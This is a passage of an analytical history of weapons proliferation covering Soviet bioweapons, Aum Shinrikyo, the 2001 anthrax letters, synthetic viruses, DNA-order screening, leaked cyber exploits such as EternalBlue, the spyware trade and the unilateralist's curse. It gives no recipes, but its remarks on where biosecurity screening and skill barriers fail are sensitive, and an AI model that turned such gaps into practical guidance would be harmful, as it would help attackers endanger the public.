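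The treaty has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block action. The Soviet Union was a permanent member and one of the three governments the treaty named as its official keepers. At about the time the treaty came into force, it began greatly expanding its biological weapons programme under Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also did real pharmaceutical work.

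In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American scientists argued about that explanation for more than a decade, and the biologist Matthew Meselson found it plausible for a time. In the early 1990s he led a team that mapped the victims' movements and found that nearly all of them had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. By then the Soviet biological weapons programme was no longer secret. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran an institute in its Biopreparat network, had defected to Britain in 1989, and President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

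Its size is still uncertain. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of reviews of Ouagrham-Gormley's book on the subject, repeats figures of hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria and scores of tons of smallpox and plague. But these figures come from another defector's newspaper account.

The Soviet programme made slow progress despite its resources. Ouagrham-Gormley and a colleague interviewed veterans of the Soviet and American programmes. At Vector, a Siberian institute founded in the 1970s, accomplished virologists spent about five years learning weapons work, even with specialists from an older facility to teach them. American veterans, who had started with no one to learn from, estimated that their own learning took about two decades. Ouagrham-Gormley counts the Soviet Union and the United States as the only countries that succeeded, and then only to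 a limited degree. Management was part of the problem. Rigid planning and secrecy led Soviet staff to follow "correct" procedures and sometimes to fake results, according to Eden and colleagues' summary of her book.

If the capability depended on people's expertise, the Soviet collapse threatened to spread it. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a study of a former production plant in Kazakhstan, concludes that money, recipes and equipment could not replace the weapons scientists' experience. Western governments acted on a similar view in the 1990s when they paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research.

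### The failure of the verification protocol

The treaty's members began studying verification in 1991 and negotiating a protocol in 1995. By the spring of 2001 Tibor Tóth, the Hungarian diplomat chairing the talks, had produced a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required each state to declare its most relevant sites, such as high-containment laboratories and vaccine plants, and to accept occasional visits from an international body, which could also investigate suspected violations. On 25 July 2001 the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft. He said it would not help catch cheats, and that visits would put American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk. The talks ended without an agreement.

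Experience elsewhere gave the American objection some support. In January 1991 British and American officials toured four Biopreparat sites. They left convinced that they had seen a weapons programme, but their hosts denied everything and the visitors could not prove it. In Iraq, UN inspectors with much stronger powers than the protocol offered took four years to get the government to admit that it had made biological weapons. Iraq had told them that its main production plant, al-Hakam, made animal feed.

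But the inspectors did get the admission, largely by comparing Iraq's import records with what its hospitals could plausibly have used. Declarations and visits give investigators claims to check against other evidence, and a government that has to invent a cover story for each site is more likely to be caught than one that nobody questions. The protocol would probably have exposed few violators on its own. Without it, the treaty's members had voluntary annual reports, which for decades most did not file, and from 2006 a support office of three people. In December 2022 they agreed to set up a working group to discuss verification again.

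Even if it had been adopted, the draft protocol would have dealt only with states. A private group had already tried to use biological weapons before the protocol failed, and the American anthrax letters were mailed two months afterward.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious sect that grew out of a yoga studio in the 1980s and came to believe it should hasten the end of the world. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, calls its biological weapons programme the most extensive yet discovered outside a state. The sect had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, and one of its leaders put its wealth at about $1.5 billion (Olson, *Aum Shinrikyo*, 1999). Much of what outsiders know about the biological work comes from a team under Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary. The team's report, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), draws on interviews and correspondence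 with former leaders, some on death row.

In early 1990 the sect's leader, Shoko Asahara, ran for parliament with a slate of followers and lost badly. He then ordered sect members to make botulinum toxin, one of the most potent poisons known. They produced perhaps 450 tonnes of yellow liquid and sprayed it from trucks near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace. Nobody fell ill or noticed the attacks. The liquid had no effect on mice, and a member who fell into a tank of it nearly drowned but showed no sign of poisoning.

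The sect tried anthrax next. In the summer of 1993 members pumped a liquid suspension of the bacteria from the roof of their eight-storey building in Kameido, a district of Tokyo. On 1 July neighbours made 118 complaints about the smell. Officials collected some of the fluid and refrigerated it for six years before scientists examined it. *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* (Takahashi, Keim and colleagues, 2004) reports that it contained a strain used in Japan to vaccinate animals, which is generally harmless to healthy people. Doctors at 39 nearby clinics and hospitals remembered no case that looked like anthrax.

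Meanwhile the sect's chemists had made sarin, a nerve agent. Members released it in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 and on five Tokyo subway trains in March 1995. *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), from CNAS, the think tank that published Danzig's study, puts the toll of the two attacks at 20 people dead and thousands more ill. Danzig explained the difference by saying that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, while growing bacteria takes hands-on skill that comes only from practice. The sect's chief biologist had trained on viruses, but both of its main biological agents came from bacteria.

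Aum's organisation also held back its weapons work. Asahara's lieutenants exaggerated their progress to please him. When they failed with one agent they switched to another, which by Ouagrham-Gormley's account in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012) meant starting to learn again. She argues that hidden programmes suffer most because their members cannot freely share what they know, and she includes Aum among her cases. Fear of the police delayed the programme too, although no one was looking for it. The sect avoided ordering its microbes from established collections because police might have traced the purchase through their records. In late 1990 it dismantled its weapons facilities after the police, who knew nothing about the weapons, arrested three leaders over a land fraud.

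Bleek doubts that fixing any single mistake would have made the effort succeed, because the sect had made several others. He also warns against taking too much comfort in the sect's incompetence, and the record supports him. The sect failed repeatedly over about five years, faced no consequences because the authorities did not understand what they were smelling, and kept trying until it found a weapon that worked.

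### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 someone posted at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) records 22 infections and five deaths. About 10,000 more people took antibiotics as a precaution. The spores contaminated 35 postal facilities and mailrooms, and the main sorting centre in Washington stayed closed for 26 months.

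At first the FBI did not know whether a state, a terrorist network or one person had sent the 2001 anthrax letters. Its task force worked more than 600,000 hours over seven years and examined more than 1,000 possible suspects. In 2002 it became widely known that the FBI was investigating Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. The spores belonged to the Ames strain, which researchers in Texas had isolated in 1981 and sent to that laboratory. By 2007 genetic tests had led the FBI to a single flask there, created and maintained by Bruce Ivins, an anthrax specialist. Hatfill was innocent and had never had access to the flask. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, and the Justice Department concluded that he had acted alone.

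No court ever tested that conclusion, and two official reviews found weaknesses in the science, though neither took a position on Ivins's guilt. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) agreed that the spores were of the Ames strain and shared genetic features with those in the flask. But its committee thought the same mutations might have arisen separately in another laboratory, a possibility the FBI had not fully explored. *Anthrax* (2014), from Congress's audit office, the GAO, found the genetic tests generally valid but faulted the FBI for poor control over how laboratories had taken samples and for not including any measure of uncertainty.

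Frontline's *New Report Casts Doubt on FBI Anthrax Investigation* (2014) reports the FBI's reply that it had never relied on genetic evidence alone. The rest of the case was circumstantial, including Ivins's unusual night hours in the laboratory before each mailing. His lawyer answered that many scientists doubted one person could have done the work in the time available, in a busy building, without being seen.

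The doubts about Ivins matter less for proliferation than for justice. Nobody has recorded another natural outbreak of the Ames strain, so the attacker's material almost certainly came, directly or indirectly, from a laboratory's stock. If the FBI was right, one trained employee did what Aum, with thousands of members and a fortune, could not, because his job had already given him the organism and years of practice with it. The need for tacit knowledge is therefore much less of a barrier to insiders than to outsiders like Aum. Governments usually respond to an attack by paying more laboratories to work on defences, which also increases the number of insiders. In 2002 Congress tightened registration and background checks for people who handle dangerous agents, while spending on biodefence rose several-fold.

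Attribution was also slow, even though the attack took place on American soil and investigators had the physical evidence. The government took seven years to name a culprit and named the wrong man along the way. A government cannot rely much on the threat of punishment when identifying an attacker is this slow and error-prone. Anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, so the harm was at least limited to the people the letters had exposed.

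### Viruses made from written sequences

As far as anyone knows, both of these attackers used organisms from nature or from a laboratory's stock. In 2002 Eckard Wimmer and two colleagues at Stony Brook University in New York showed that they could build infectious poliovirus from its published genetic sequence and commercially made DNA. Restricting access to samples of a virus could therefore no longer guarantee control over who had it. The work took about three years and had about $300,000 in funding from the Pentagon's research agency.

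Three years later scientists in the United States reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed perhaps 50 million people and no longer existed. A group under Jeffery Taubenberger had spent about nine years recovering its sequence from preserved tissue and from a victim's body in the Alaskan permafrost. Terrence Tumpey then worked alone with the live virus under high containment at the government's disease-control laboratory in Atlanta. The new federal National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity reviewed the paper and supported publication because it judged that other scientists could use the findings to prepare for the next pandemic.

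The same board reached a different verdict in December 2011, when it asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details of two experiments on H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it hardly ever spread from person to person. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had separately altered it so that it spread through the air between ferrets, the usual laboratory stand-in for people. Supporters of full publication argued that health officials needed to know which mutations to watch for, while critics argued that the same list would help an attacker or lead to an accident in a less careful laboratory.

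The American government had paid for much of the research but had not classified it, so it could only ask for details to be withheld. Nor could officials find a workable way to give the details to some scientists and not others. In March 2012, after seeing revised papers, the board reversed itself and supported publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both appeared in full. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he could send his manuscript abroad, and he obtained one under protest. The American government's strongest means of control was funding. From 2014 to 2017 it stopped paying for some experiments of this kind, but this did not affect laboratories funded by other sponsors.

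In January 2018 David Evans and colleagues at the University of Alberta published their synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox that no one had found in nature for decades. They wanted to use it as the basis for a safer smallpox vaccine, and a drug company funded the work. The project cost about $100,000 and took about half a year. The horsepox genome is some 28 times as long as that of poliovirus, so the cost per letter of genetic code fell from about $40 for poliovirus to less than 50 cents for horsepox. The comparison is rough, because neither figure covers training the scientists or the laboratories they already had.

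Critics, including the biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz, objected that the vaccine had little advantage over existing ones and that the paper would help anyone who wanted to recreate smallpox. Evans thought such work was already plainly feasible and that governments should face that fact, and both sides may be right. Smallpox was the one major agent to which governments came close to controlling access, because the known stocks were kept in two guarded freezers. The horsepox work suggested that a determined laboratory might be able to make the virus without them.

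### Screening orders for DNA

These projects depended on companies that make DNA to order, and the companies can refuse orders. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* ordered a short, harmless piece of the smallpox virus's sequence, and the firm sent it to a house in London without checking what it was.

A company that screens its orders first uses software to compare the requested sequence with a database of known genes and look for close matches to dangerous organisms. Many matches are innocent because harmless relatives share much of the same genetic sequence, so a trained biologist has to review them. The company also checks whether the customer and their institution exist and have a plausible use for the material. If the answers are unsatisfactory, it can decline the order and tell the authorities.

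Five leading firms formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common screening procedure. The procedure had no legal force, but the consortium later estimated that its members had about 80% of the world market. The US government published voluntary guidance in 2010. An attacker needs only one supplier, however, and firms outside the consortium could screen less or not at all. By the end of 2022, no country legally required them to screen. As the price of DNA fell, the time an expert spent checking an order became a larger share of its cost, which gave an advantage to competitors who skipped the check. Laboratories could also buy machines to make DNA themselves, with no outside supplier to check what they made.

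Screening also covers only one way of obtaining a pathogen. It would not have stopped the sender of the anthrax letters, or Aum, which took its organisms from soil and probably from a sympathiser. The customer check is weakest against someone in Ivins's position, who has a real laboratory and a legitimate reason to order. Screening is most useful for viruses that an attacker cannot easily find in nature, such as smallpox and the 1918 influenza, and that is a good reason for a government to require it. A government can impose this requirement only on firms in its own territory, but it can also forbid its laboratories to buy from foreign suppliers that do not screen.

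### Falling costs and the need for skill

Cheap DNA encouraged the view that biology was becoming open to everyone. Students built organisms for an annual competition, hobbyists set up community laboratories, and companies began selling services that did work which had once filled a doctoral thesis. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* calls this account a set of "myths" and questions whether easier access increases the threat. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* points out that leading synthetic biologists helped create the account by promoting their field with a promise to remove the need for craft skill, which then alarmed security officials.

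The sceptics have good evidence that the work itself is hard. *Dual-Use Research and Technological Diffusion* cites interviews with Wimmer's group indicating that even virologists who knew the system found the poliovirus experiment slow and difficult to repeat. Ouagrham-Gormley once asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon. He said it would be easy. When she asked him to go through the stages, he thought of something else they would need to know at each one, until he conceded that it was not so simple.

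Her evidence is strongest for the weapons those programmes wanted, which had to infect many people directly and so required large quantities and a means of delivery. A contagious virus spreads without either. An attacker would still have to obtain it and keep it alive, but would avoid some of the hardest stages on the scientist's list. Newer tools may shorten the list further. Eden and colleagues note that the gene-editing method CRISPR appeared as Ouagrham-Gormley was finishing her book, and they leave open how much tacit knowledge it still requires. The same question now arises about AI. In *Revolution or Evolution?*, Bajema and Zarka (2025) expect AI to change weapons development gradually.

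Alarming forecasts of biological attacks have a poor record. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that after the Aum and anthrax attacks, several senior American figures predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. No such attack with a biological agent followed. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* finds few attempts and counts only the anthrax letters as a successful attack with a highly dangerous pathogen. The largest other case was in 1984, when a sect poisoned food in Oregon with salmonella, making 751 people ill and killing none.

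This record is reassuring but short. No group or individual is known to have killed hundreds of people with a disease in the 48 years from 1975 to 2022. If the annual chance of such an attack was constant, 48 years without one is still consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a chance of up to about 6% a year, or nearly one in two per decade. The chance could also rise if the number of people with the necessary skill is growing. Like enriched uranium, this skill is necessary and scarce, but inspectors cannot see or seize it, and universities are meant to teach it. Its scarcity has probably done more than the Convention to keep biological weapons away from private groups, but no government created that scarcity for this purpose or can count on it lasting.

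## Cyber weapons, 2010 to 2023: code that leaks and is reused

The need for tacit knowledge has kept most groups from making biological weapons. In computing, an expert can write much of their tacit knowledge into a program that someone with much less training can run.

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider make a program do something its owner would not allow, such as run the outsider's commands. An exploit is code that uses the flaw. Writing a reliable exploit is a separate job from finding the flaw, and often takes weeks. A patch is the software maker's fix. A zero-day is a vulnerability the maker doesn't yet know about, and so has had zero days to fix. Most attackers don't need one, because they can guess passwords, trick employees or use old flaws that the victim never patched.

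Like any file, an exploit takes almost no effort to copy. Using one can also reveal how it works, because unlike a bomb, which destroys itself, an exploit arrives on the victim's computer, where a security firm may find and analyze it. However, a patch can disable an exploit on every computer whose owner installs the patch, without any government having to track down the copies, while nothing comparable can make stolen plutonium useless.

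### Stuxnet

In June 2010 a security firm in Belarus found Stuxnet, a worm (a program that copies itself between computers). It used four zero-days in Microsoft's Windows. At Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, it changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing the operators normal readings. Outside analysts estimate that it ruined about 1,000 centrifuges. The *New York Times* reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had built it together, but neither government has officially confirmed this.

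Stuxnet also spread beyond its target. The security firm Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers by September 2010, many of them outside Iran. These infections did little harm because the designers had limited the sabotage to one particular arrangement of industrial equipment. Other attackers then reused the parts that didn't depend on that equipment. In August 2010, Microsoft patched one of the four flaws Stuxnet exploited, which was in the way Windows displays shortcut icons. Six years later, according to the security firm Kaspersky, about a quarter of its users who encountered any exploit encountered one for that flaw. No one is known to have reused the centrifuge sabotage, which depended on detailed intelligence about a single plant.

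A victim can also copy the idea of an attack without its code. In August 2012 attackers wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, and American officials blamed Iran. In a 2013 document that *The Intercept* later published, NSA analysts wrote that Iran had learned from an earlier attack on its own oil industry.

### EternalBlue

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had an exploit called EternalBlue. It used a flaw in how Windows shares files over a network, and could break into a computer without the user clicking on anything.

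| Date | Event | Days after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| By about 2012 | The NSA is using EternalBlue | |
| August 2016 | A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers publishes some NSA tools and offers to auction others | |
| January 2017 | The group posts screenshots that show it has EternalBlue | |
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft releases a patch | 0 |
| 14 April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 |
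| 12 May 2017 | WannaCry begins to spread | 59 |
| 27 June 2017 | NotPetya begins to spread | 105 |

Former NSA employees described the tool's early years in *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a May 2017 *Washington Post* report syndicated in the *Daily Herald*. The tool often crashed the computers it attacked, so a senior supervisor had to approve each target. Some officials discussed whether the flaw it exploited was too dangerous to keep from Microsoft. But one former employee called the intelligence the tool produced "unreal", and the agency kept using it for more than five years.

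The Shadow Brokers' first auction failed to attract the governments and companies they had named as possible buyers. Russo, a fellow at Indiana University, interprets the screenshots the group posted in January as a warning to the NSA. After learning of the theft, the agency warned Microsoft, which had a patch ready a month before the exploit became public. Nobody outside the investigation knows how the group got the tools. Harold Martin, an NSA contractor, had taken home a huge collection of secret files that included the same tools, but prosecutors never accused him of passing them on.

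WannaCry was ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. Its creators combined EternalBlue with code that made it spread by itself, and it reached more than 300,000 computers. It disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Marcus Hutchins, a 22-year-old British researcher, slowed its spread the same day by registering a web address he had found in its code, which turned out to work as an off switch. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. The attackers collected only about $140,000 in ransom. Cyence, a firm that models risk for insurers, put the total losses at up to $4 billion, and other published estimates are twice as high.

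NotPetya looked like ransomware, but its victims had no way to recover their files. The attackers, whom the United States later identified as Russian military intelligence officers, hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread from Ukraine to multinational companies that did business there, and to Russia's own state oil company. Tom Bossert, President Trump's former homeland security adviser, confirmed to *Wired* a White House estimate of more than $10 billion in damage. The six largest company losses in *Wired*'s account, led by the drug maker Merck's $870 million, total about $2.3 billion, so most of the estimate covers losses that *Wired* did not itemise.

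North Korea and then Russia used EternalBlue, an American intelligence tool, within fifteen weeks of the patch. Criminals also used it to steal bank details. A Chinese group may not have needed the leak. Symantec reported in 2019 that the group, which it called Buckeye, had been using versions of NSA tools since March 2016, and suggested that the hackers might have rebuilt them from traces of an NSA attack. States did the worst damage with EternalBlue, which is the standard example of a leaked cyber weapon. The leak mainly saved North Korea and Russia time, since both could have paid people to find other flaws.

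### The patch gap

The patch gap is the time between a flaw becoming known or fixable and the fix being installed. The flaw that EternalBlue exploits went unpatched for at least five years because the people who knew about it didn't tell Microsoft. After Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017, the gap for each computer depended on when its owner installed it.

Owners have reasons to delay an update. A hospital may need to check that it won't disable a scanner, and a factory may have to stop production to install it. Some owners don't know they still run the old program. Microsoft no longer supported Windows XP, released in 2001, and at first gave the XP patch only to customers who paid for extended support. It released that patch for free the day after WannaCry struck.

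Releasing a patch can also help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of the program to find what changed. Computers without the patch are then in more danger than before. If 99% of 100 million computers are patched promptly, a million are still open to attack. Patched computers are not entirely safe either. NotPetya collected passwords from the computers it infected and used them to enter patched ones on the same network.

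In CyberScoop's *The leaked NSA hacking tool that will wreak havoc*, former American intelligence officials predicted that EternalBlue would trouble defenders for years. Millions of systems were still vulnerable in late 2018. But people also blamed EternalBlue for attacks that did not involve it. The *New York Times* linked it to the ransomware that paralysed Baltimore's city government in 2019, but one of the reporters later wrote that it had not been responsible.

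Governments can patch their own computers faster without anyone else's agreement. Since November 2021, the American cybersecurity agency CISA has published a list of flaws that attackers are known to be using, and it orders federal civilian agencies to patch them by a deadline. For new flaws, the deadline was at first usually two weeks.

### Deciding which flaws to disclose

A government that finds a software flaw can report it, which protects its own citizens, or keep it for spying. In the United States, the NSA long made this choice internally. In spring 2014 the Obama administration set up a review that also included the FBI, the CIA and the Department of Homeland Security, and the White House published the rules in November 2017. Officials weigh a flaw's intelligence value against how widely people use the software and how likely others are to find it.

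Keith Alexander, who ran the NSA until 2014, said the government reports about 90% of the flaws it knows about. That figure offers limited reassurance because it counts a trivial flaw and one like EternalBlue equally. Richard Ledgett, a former deputy director, told the *Post* that disclosing everything would be "unilateral disarmament", the Daily Herald reported. The Conversation's *Should spies use secret software vulnerabilities?* argues for disclosure, saying that users would have had far longer to protect themselves if the NSA had told Microsoft five years earlier.

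Much of this dispute depends on how often two people find the same flaw. If they rarely do, keeping a flaw secret costs the public little. Two studies from 2017 gave different answers. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND examined about 200 zero-day exploits from a private research group and estimated that outsiders discover 5.7% of such flaws in a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used public reports of flaws in browsers and other common software, and estimated 15% to 20%. If the annual chance is r and stays constant, the chance that someone else finds a flaw within five years is

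1 − (1 − r)^5

This gives about 25% using the RAND figure and 56% using a rate of 15%. The RAND data are closer to what an intelligence agency holds, because they come from people who were looking for flaws to exploit. Neither figure includes theft, which is how EternalBlue became public. An agency that cannot protect its tools should therefore disclose more flaws than these rates alone would justify.

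### The commercial market

A government without an agency like the NSA can buy zero-days from exploit brokers, who pay independent researchers for them and resell them, mainly to governments. In 2015 one broker, Zerodium, publicly offered up to $1 million for a way to hack an iPhone, and in 2019 it offered up to $2 million.

Spyware firms sell a complete service. The best known is NSO Group, an Israeli company whose product, Pegasus, gives the customer access to a phone's messages, microphone and camera. When Apple or Google patches a flaw, NSO looks for another, so the customer needs no exploit writers of its own. In 2021 Google's researchers examined a Pegasus exploit that infected iPhones without the owner tapping anything, and compared it with the work of a handful of states. NSO says it sells only to vetted government agencies for use against crime and terrorism, but researchers have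 found Pegasus on the phones of journalists, dissidents and politicians in many countries.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimated in 2023 that at least 80 countries had bought commercial intrusion tools over the previous decade. *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) gives a later British intelligence estimate of about 100. Most of these tools have gone to states, and the people most at risk have often been the buyer's own critics. But companies' tools can leak, just as government agencies' tools can. In 2015 an intruder published the files of Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, and within days criminals were using its zero-day exploits.

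### Export controls and the researchers' objections

In December 2013 the 41 countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group that coordinated export rules for arms and dual-use goods, agreed to export controls related to "intrusion software". They wanted to stop firms from selling surveillance tools to repressive governments. The rules covered the systems that create, deliver and command intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself, which may be on a victim's phone.

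Security researchers objected when the US Commerce Department proposed its version in May 2015. A researcher who finds a flaw often has to show the software maker a working exploit, and the maker may be in another country. The proposal seemed to require an export licence for that exchange and for many tools that companies use to test their own defences, while attackers would not apply for licences. Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal uncertainty.

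The department withdrew the proposal. In 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted technology that people exchange to report flaws or respond to attacks, and the American rules took effect in March 2022. The researchers were right about the first draft, which treated exploits as goods that a few arms dealers handle, even though thousands of defenders exchange them every day.

The revised controls, however, work only if the exporting government is willing to refuse a licence. Israel, which is not a member, licenses NSO's exports through its defence ministry. It has used those licences to win diplomatic favours, according to a 2022 *New York Times* investigation.

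Sellers can also avoid export bans by going through other countries. *Policymakers Ignore Spyware Middlemen Driving Global Proliferation* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) describes an Atlantic Council study of a market with more than 500 companies and other participants in over 40 countries. When Bangladesh bought spyware from the Intellexa group in 2021, the sale went through a reseller and then a Swiss-owned broker in the British Virgin Islands. Brokers typically add only 10% to 15% to the price of an exploit. *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (Brockmann, 2026) advises governments on how to apply their existing export laws to these tools.

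### Blacklists and the Pall Mall Process

In November 2021 the United States put the Israeli firms NSO and Candiru on its Entity List, which bars American companies from supplying them without a licence. In March 2023 President Biden restricted federal agencies' use of commercial spyware that threatened national security or that foreign governments had misused. A year later the Treasury froze the American assets of Intellexa's founder and several of its companies.

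These measures cost the firms a good deal. NSO spent at least $7.6 million on US lobbying between 2020 and 2024, according to *Will NSO’s US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026), and one of its main aims was to get off the list. In November 2025 it appointed a former American ambassador to Israel as chairman. A firm that spends this much to regain access to a market presumably needs it, so a large buyer has some power to set terms.

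The spyware maker Candiru changed its name, and an American firm bought its business for $30 million in April 2025 (Panagiotopoulos, *How Little We Know About Spyware Makers' Government Ties*, 2026). Researchers at Citizen Lab and the security firm Confiant have since linked the business to spyware that reached phones, including those of Al Jazeera staff, through online advertisements (Daily Sabah, *Israeli ad firm under fire over harvesting data to deploy spyware*). The US immigration enforcement agency signed a $2 million contract in 2024 with the spyware maker Paragon, whose product later turned up in an Italian scandal over the targeting of journalists and activists.

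Britain and France began the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to agree on rules for this trade. *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025) defines proliferation as uncontrolled spread that significantly widens access and the potential for irresponsible use, so a sale to a well-supervised police force is acceptable. Governments that support the Code promise to license exports only to a specific user for a lawful purpose, to consider barring irresponsible sellers from government contracts, and to discourage former government hackers from misusing their skills. The Code is voluntary and does not cover tools that governments develop for themselves, such as EternalBlue.

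By November 2026, 27 countries had signed the Code. On 11 November the process produced a second document, which asks companies to vet customers, build in safeguards and stop sales where serious misuse is a credible risk. Martin (2026) reports in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* that only 14 of the 43 countries at the conference endorsed these guidelines, including the United States, Germany and Japan, and that firms face no penalty for ignoring them. Starks (2026) reports in *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* that the campaign group Access Now had wanted mandatory technical "kill switches".

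As of July 2026, Israel and India, where several important sellers are based, had not joined. The legal scholar Fionnuala Ní Aoláin told Panagiotopoulos that the process makes spyware look normal by setting terms for its use. That is a real drawback, but few of the roughly 100 governments that have bought spyware would support a ban. Lack of information is the more immediate problem. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a think tank, told Starks that there is no clear way to track what countries are doing at home, so nobody can tell whether the Code has stopped any sales.

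### How much skill an attack still needs

Max Smeets, a scholar of cyber conflict, argued in *No Shortcuts* (2022) that being able to copy an exploit isn't enough to shut down a country. He lists five things a serious military cyber force needs: people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisation. He considers people the most important. Besides hackers, an operation against a power station needs engineers who know the equipment, analysts who study the target, and lawyers and commanders who decide when to act. It also needs somewhere to rehearse. More than 40 states had set up military cyber commands, but Smeets found that few had done much with them.

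The attacks on Ukraine's power grid support him. In December 2015 Russian hackers cut electricity to about 230,000 customers for up to six hours. They had been inside the power companies' networks for at least six months, learning how the controls worked. The companies switched the power back on by hand. A second attack a year later blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour.

Smeets's argument is weaker when attackers don't care whom they hit. In 2016 three young Americans built Mirai, a program that took over cameras and home routers by trying common factory passwords. It used no zero-days. One of the three published the code. Within a month other people, including one under 18, had used a version of it to overwhelm a company that directs internet traffic, which cut off Twitter and Netflix for many users.

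Ransomware developers also rent their software to less expert criminals for a share of the ransom. In May 2021 a criminal using such a service broke into Colonial Pipeline's network with a single stolen password. The company, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the American east coast, shut its pipeline for five days. But the gangs that run these services need organisation too. Leaked messages from Conti, one of the largest, showed that it had salaried staff, managers and a recruitment department.

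By the end of 2023 the number of people able to cause disruption had grown much faster than the number able to cause a long blackout. The analysis firm Chainalysis counted more than $1 billion in ransom payments that year, then a record. No cyberattack is known to have killed large numbers of people at once, but Hannah Neprash and colleagues at the University of Minnesota estimated that ransomware attacks on American hospitals led to the deaths of 42 to 67 older patients between 2016 and 2021. The attackers needed no rare weapons, so better control of zero-days would probably have saved few of those patients. Backups, prompt patching and practice at working without computers would have helped more. A shortage of skilled people still limited the large attacks that Smeets had in mind, but AI systems that can find and exploit flaws could ease that shortage.

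## Theories of a world with many holders, 2016 to 2020

Shortages of uranium, laboratory skill and expert hackers have limited the spread of nuclear, biological and cyber weapons. Between 2016 and 2020 a few writers, most of them at the University of Oxford, asked what would happen if a great many people could each do something drastic. They relied mostly on thought experiments and small mathematical models, so their conclusions depend heavily on their assumptions about people.

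### The unilateralist's curse

More holders mean more chances that one of them wants to do harm. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a danger that remains even if every holder means well. In one hypothetical case, scientists working on a vaccine accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery could help both people building defences and people seeking a weapon. Most of the team think publishing is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the work at a conference, and the discovery soon becomes widely known.

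The unilateralist's curse is named after the "winner's curse" in auctions. Bidders guess what an item is worth, and the highest guess wins, so the winner has probably paid too much. When any member of a group can act alone, the person who acts is likewise the one with the most optimistic estimate of the action's value.

In the model, an act has a true value V to the common good. Each of N people sees V plus a random error and goes ahead if the result is above zero. Write F(x) for the chance that the error is below x. If V is negative, one person wrongly goes ahead with probability

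p = 1 − F(−V)

Everyone holds back with probability F(−V)^N, so the chance that at least one person goes ahead is

P = 1 − F(−V)^N

This has the same form as the chance that at least one of many holders uses a weapon, but p now measures honest misjudgement.

Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. F(1) is 0.841, so a person deciding alone goes wrong about 16% of the time. With five people, the chance that at least one goes wrong is 1 − 0.841^5, or about 58%, and with ten it is 82%, even though each person is no more careless than before. These figures assume that the errors are independent. Scientists who trained together and read the same papers tend to make the same mistakes, and if all five shared one error, the risk would fall back to 16%.

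Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, expecting little harm. Many others could have released rabbits but hadn't. A case closer to proliferation came in the late 1970s, when staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* figured out how a hydrogen bomb works and published it. Every government that knew had kept the secret, but the journalists thought nuclear secrecy did more damage than disclosure would.

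The paper proposes several ways to avoid the curse. People can pool their evidence before anyone acts, although this fails when they can't identify one another or when sharing the information is itself dangerous. They can also adjust their own estimates to account for the fact that nobody else has acted. In the paper's example, where good and bad acts are equally common, each of four people should act only if they estimate the act's value to be above 1, instead of above zero. For an act worth −1, this cuts the chance that someone goes ahead from 50% to about 9%. But it also makes good acts less likely, and an act worth +0.5 would go ahead 77% of the time instead of 99%.

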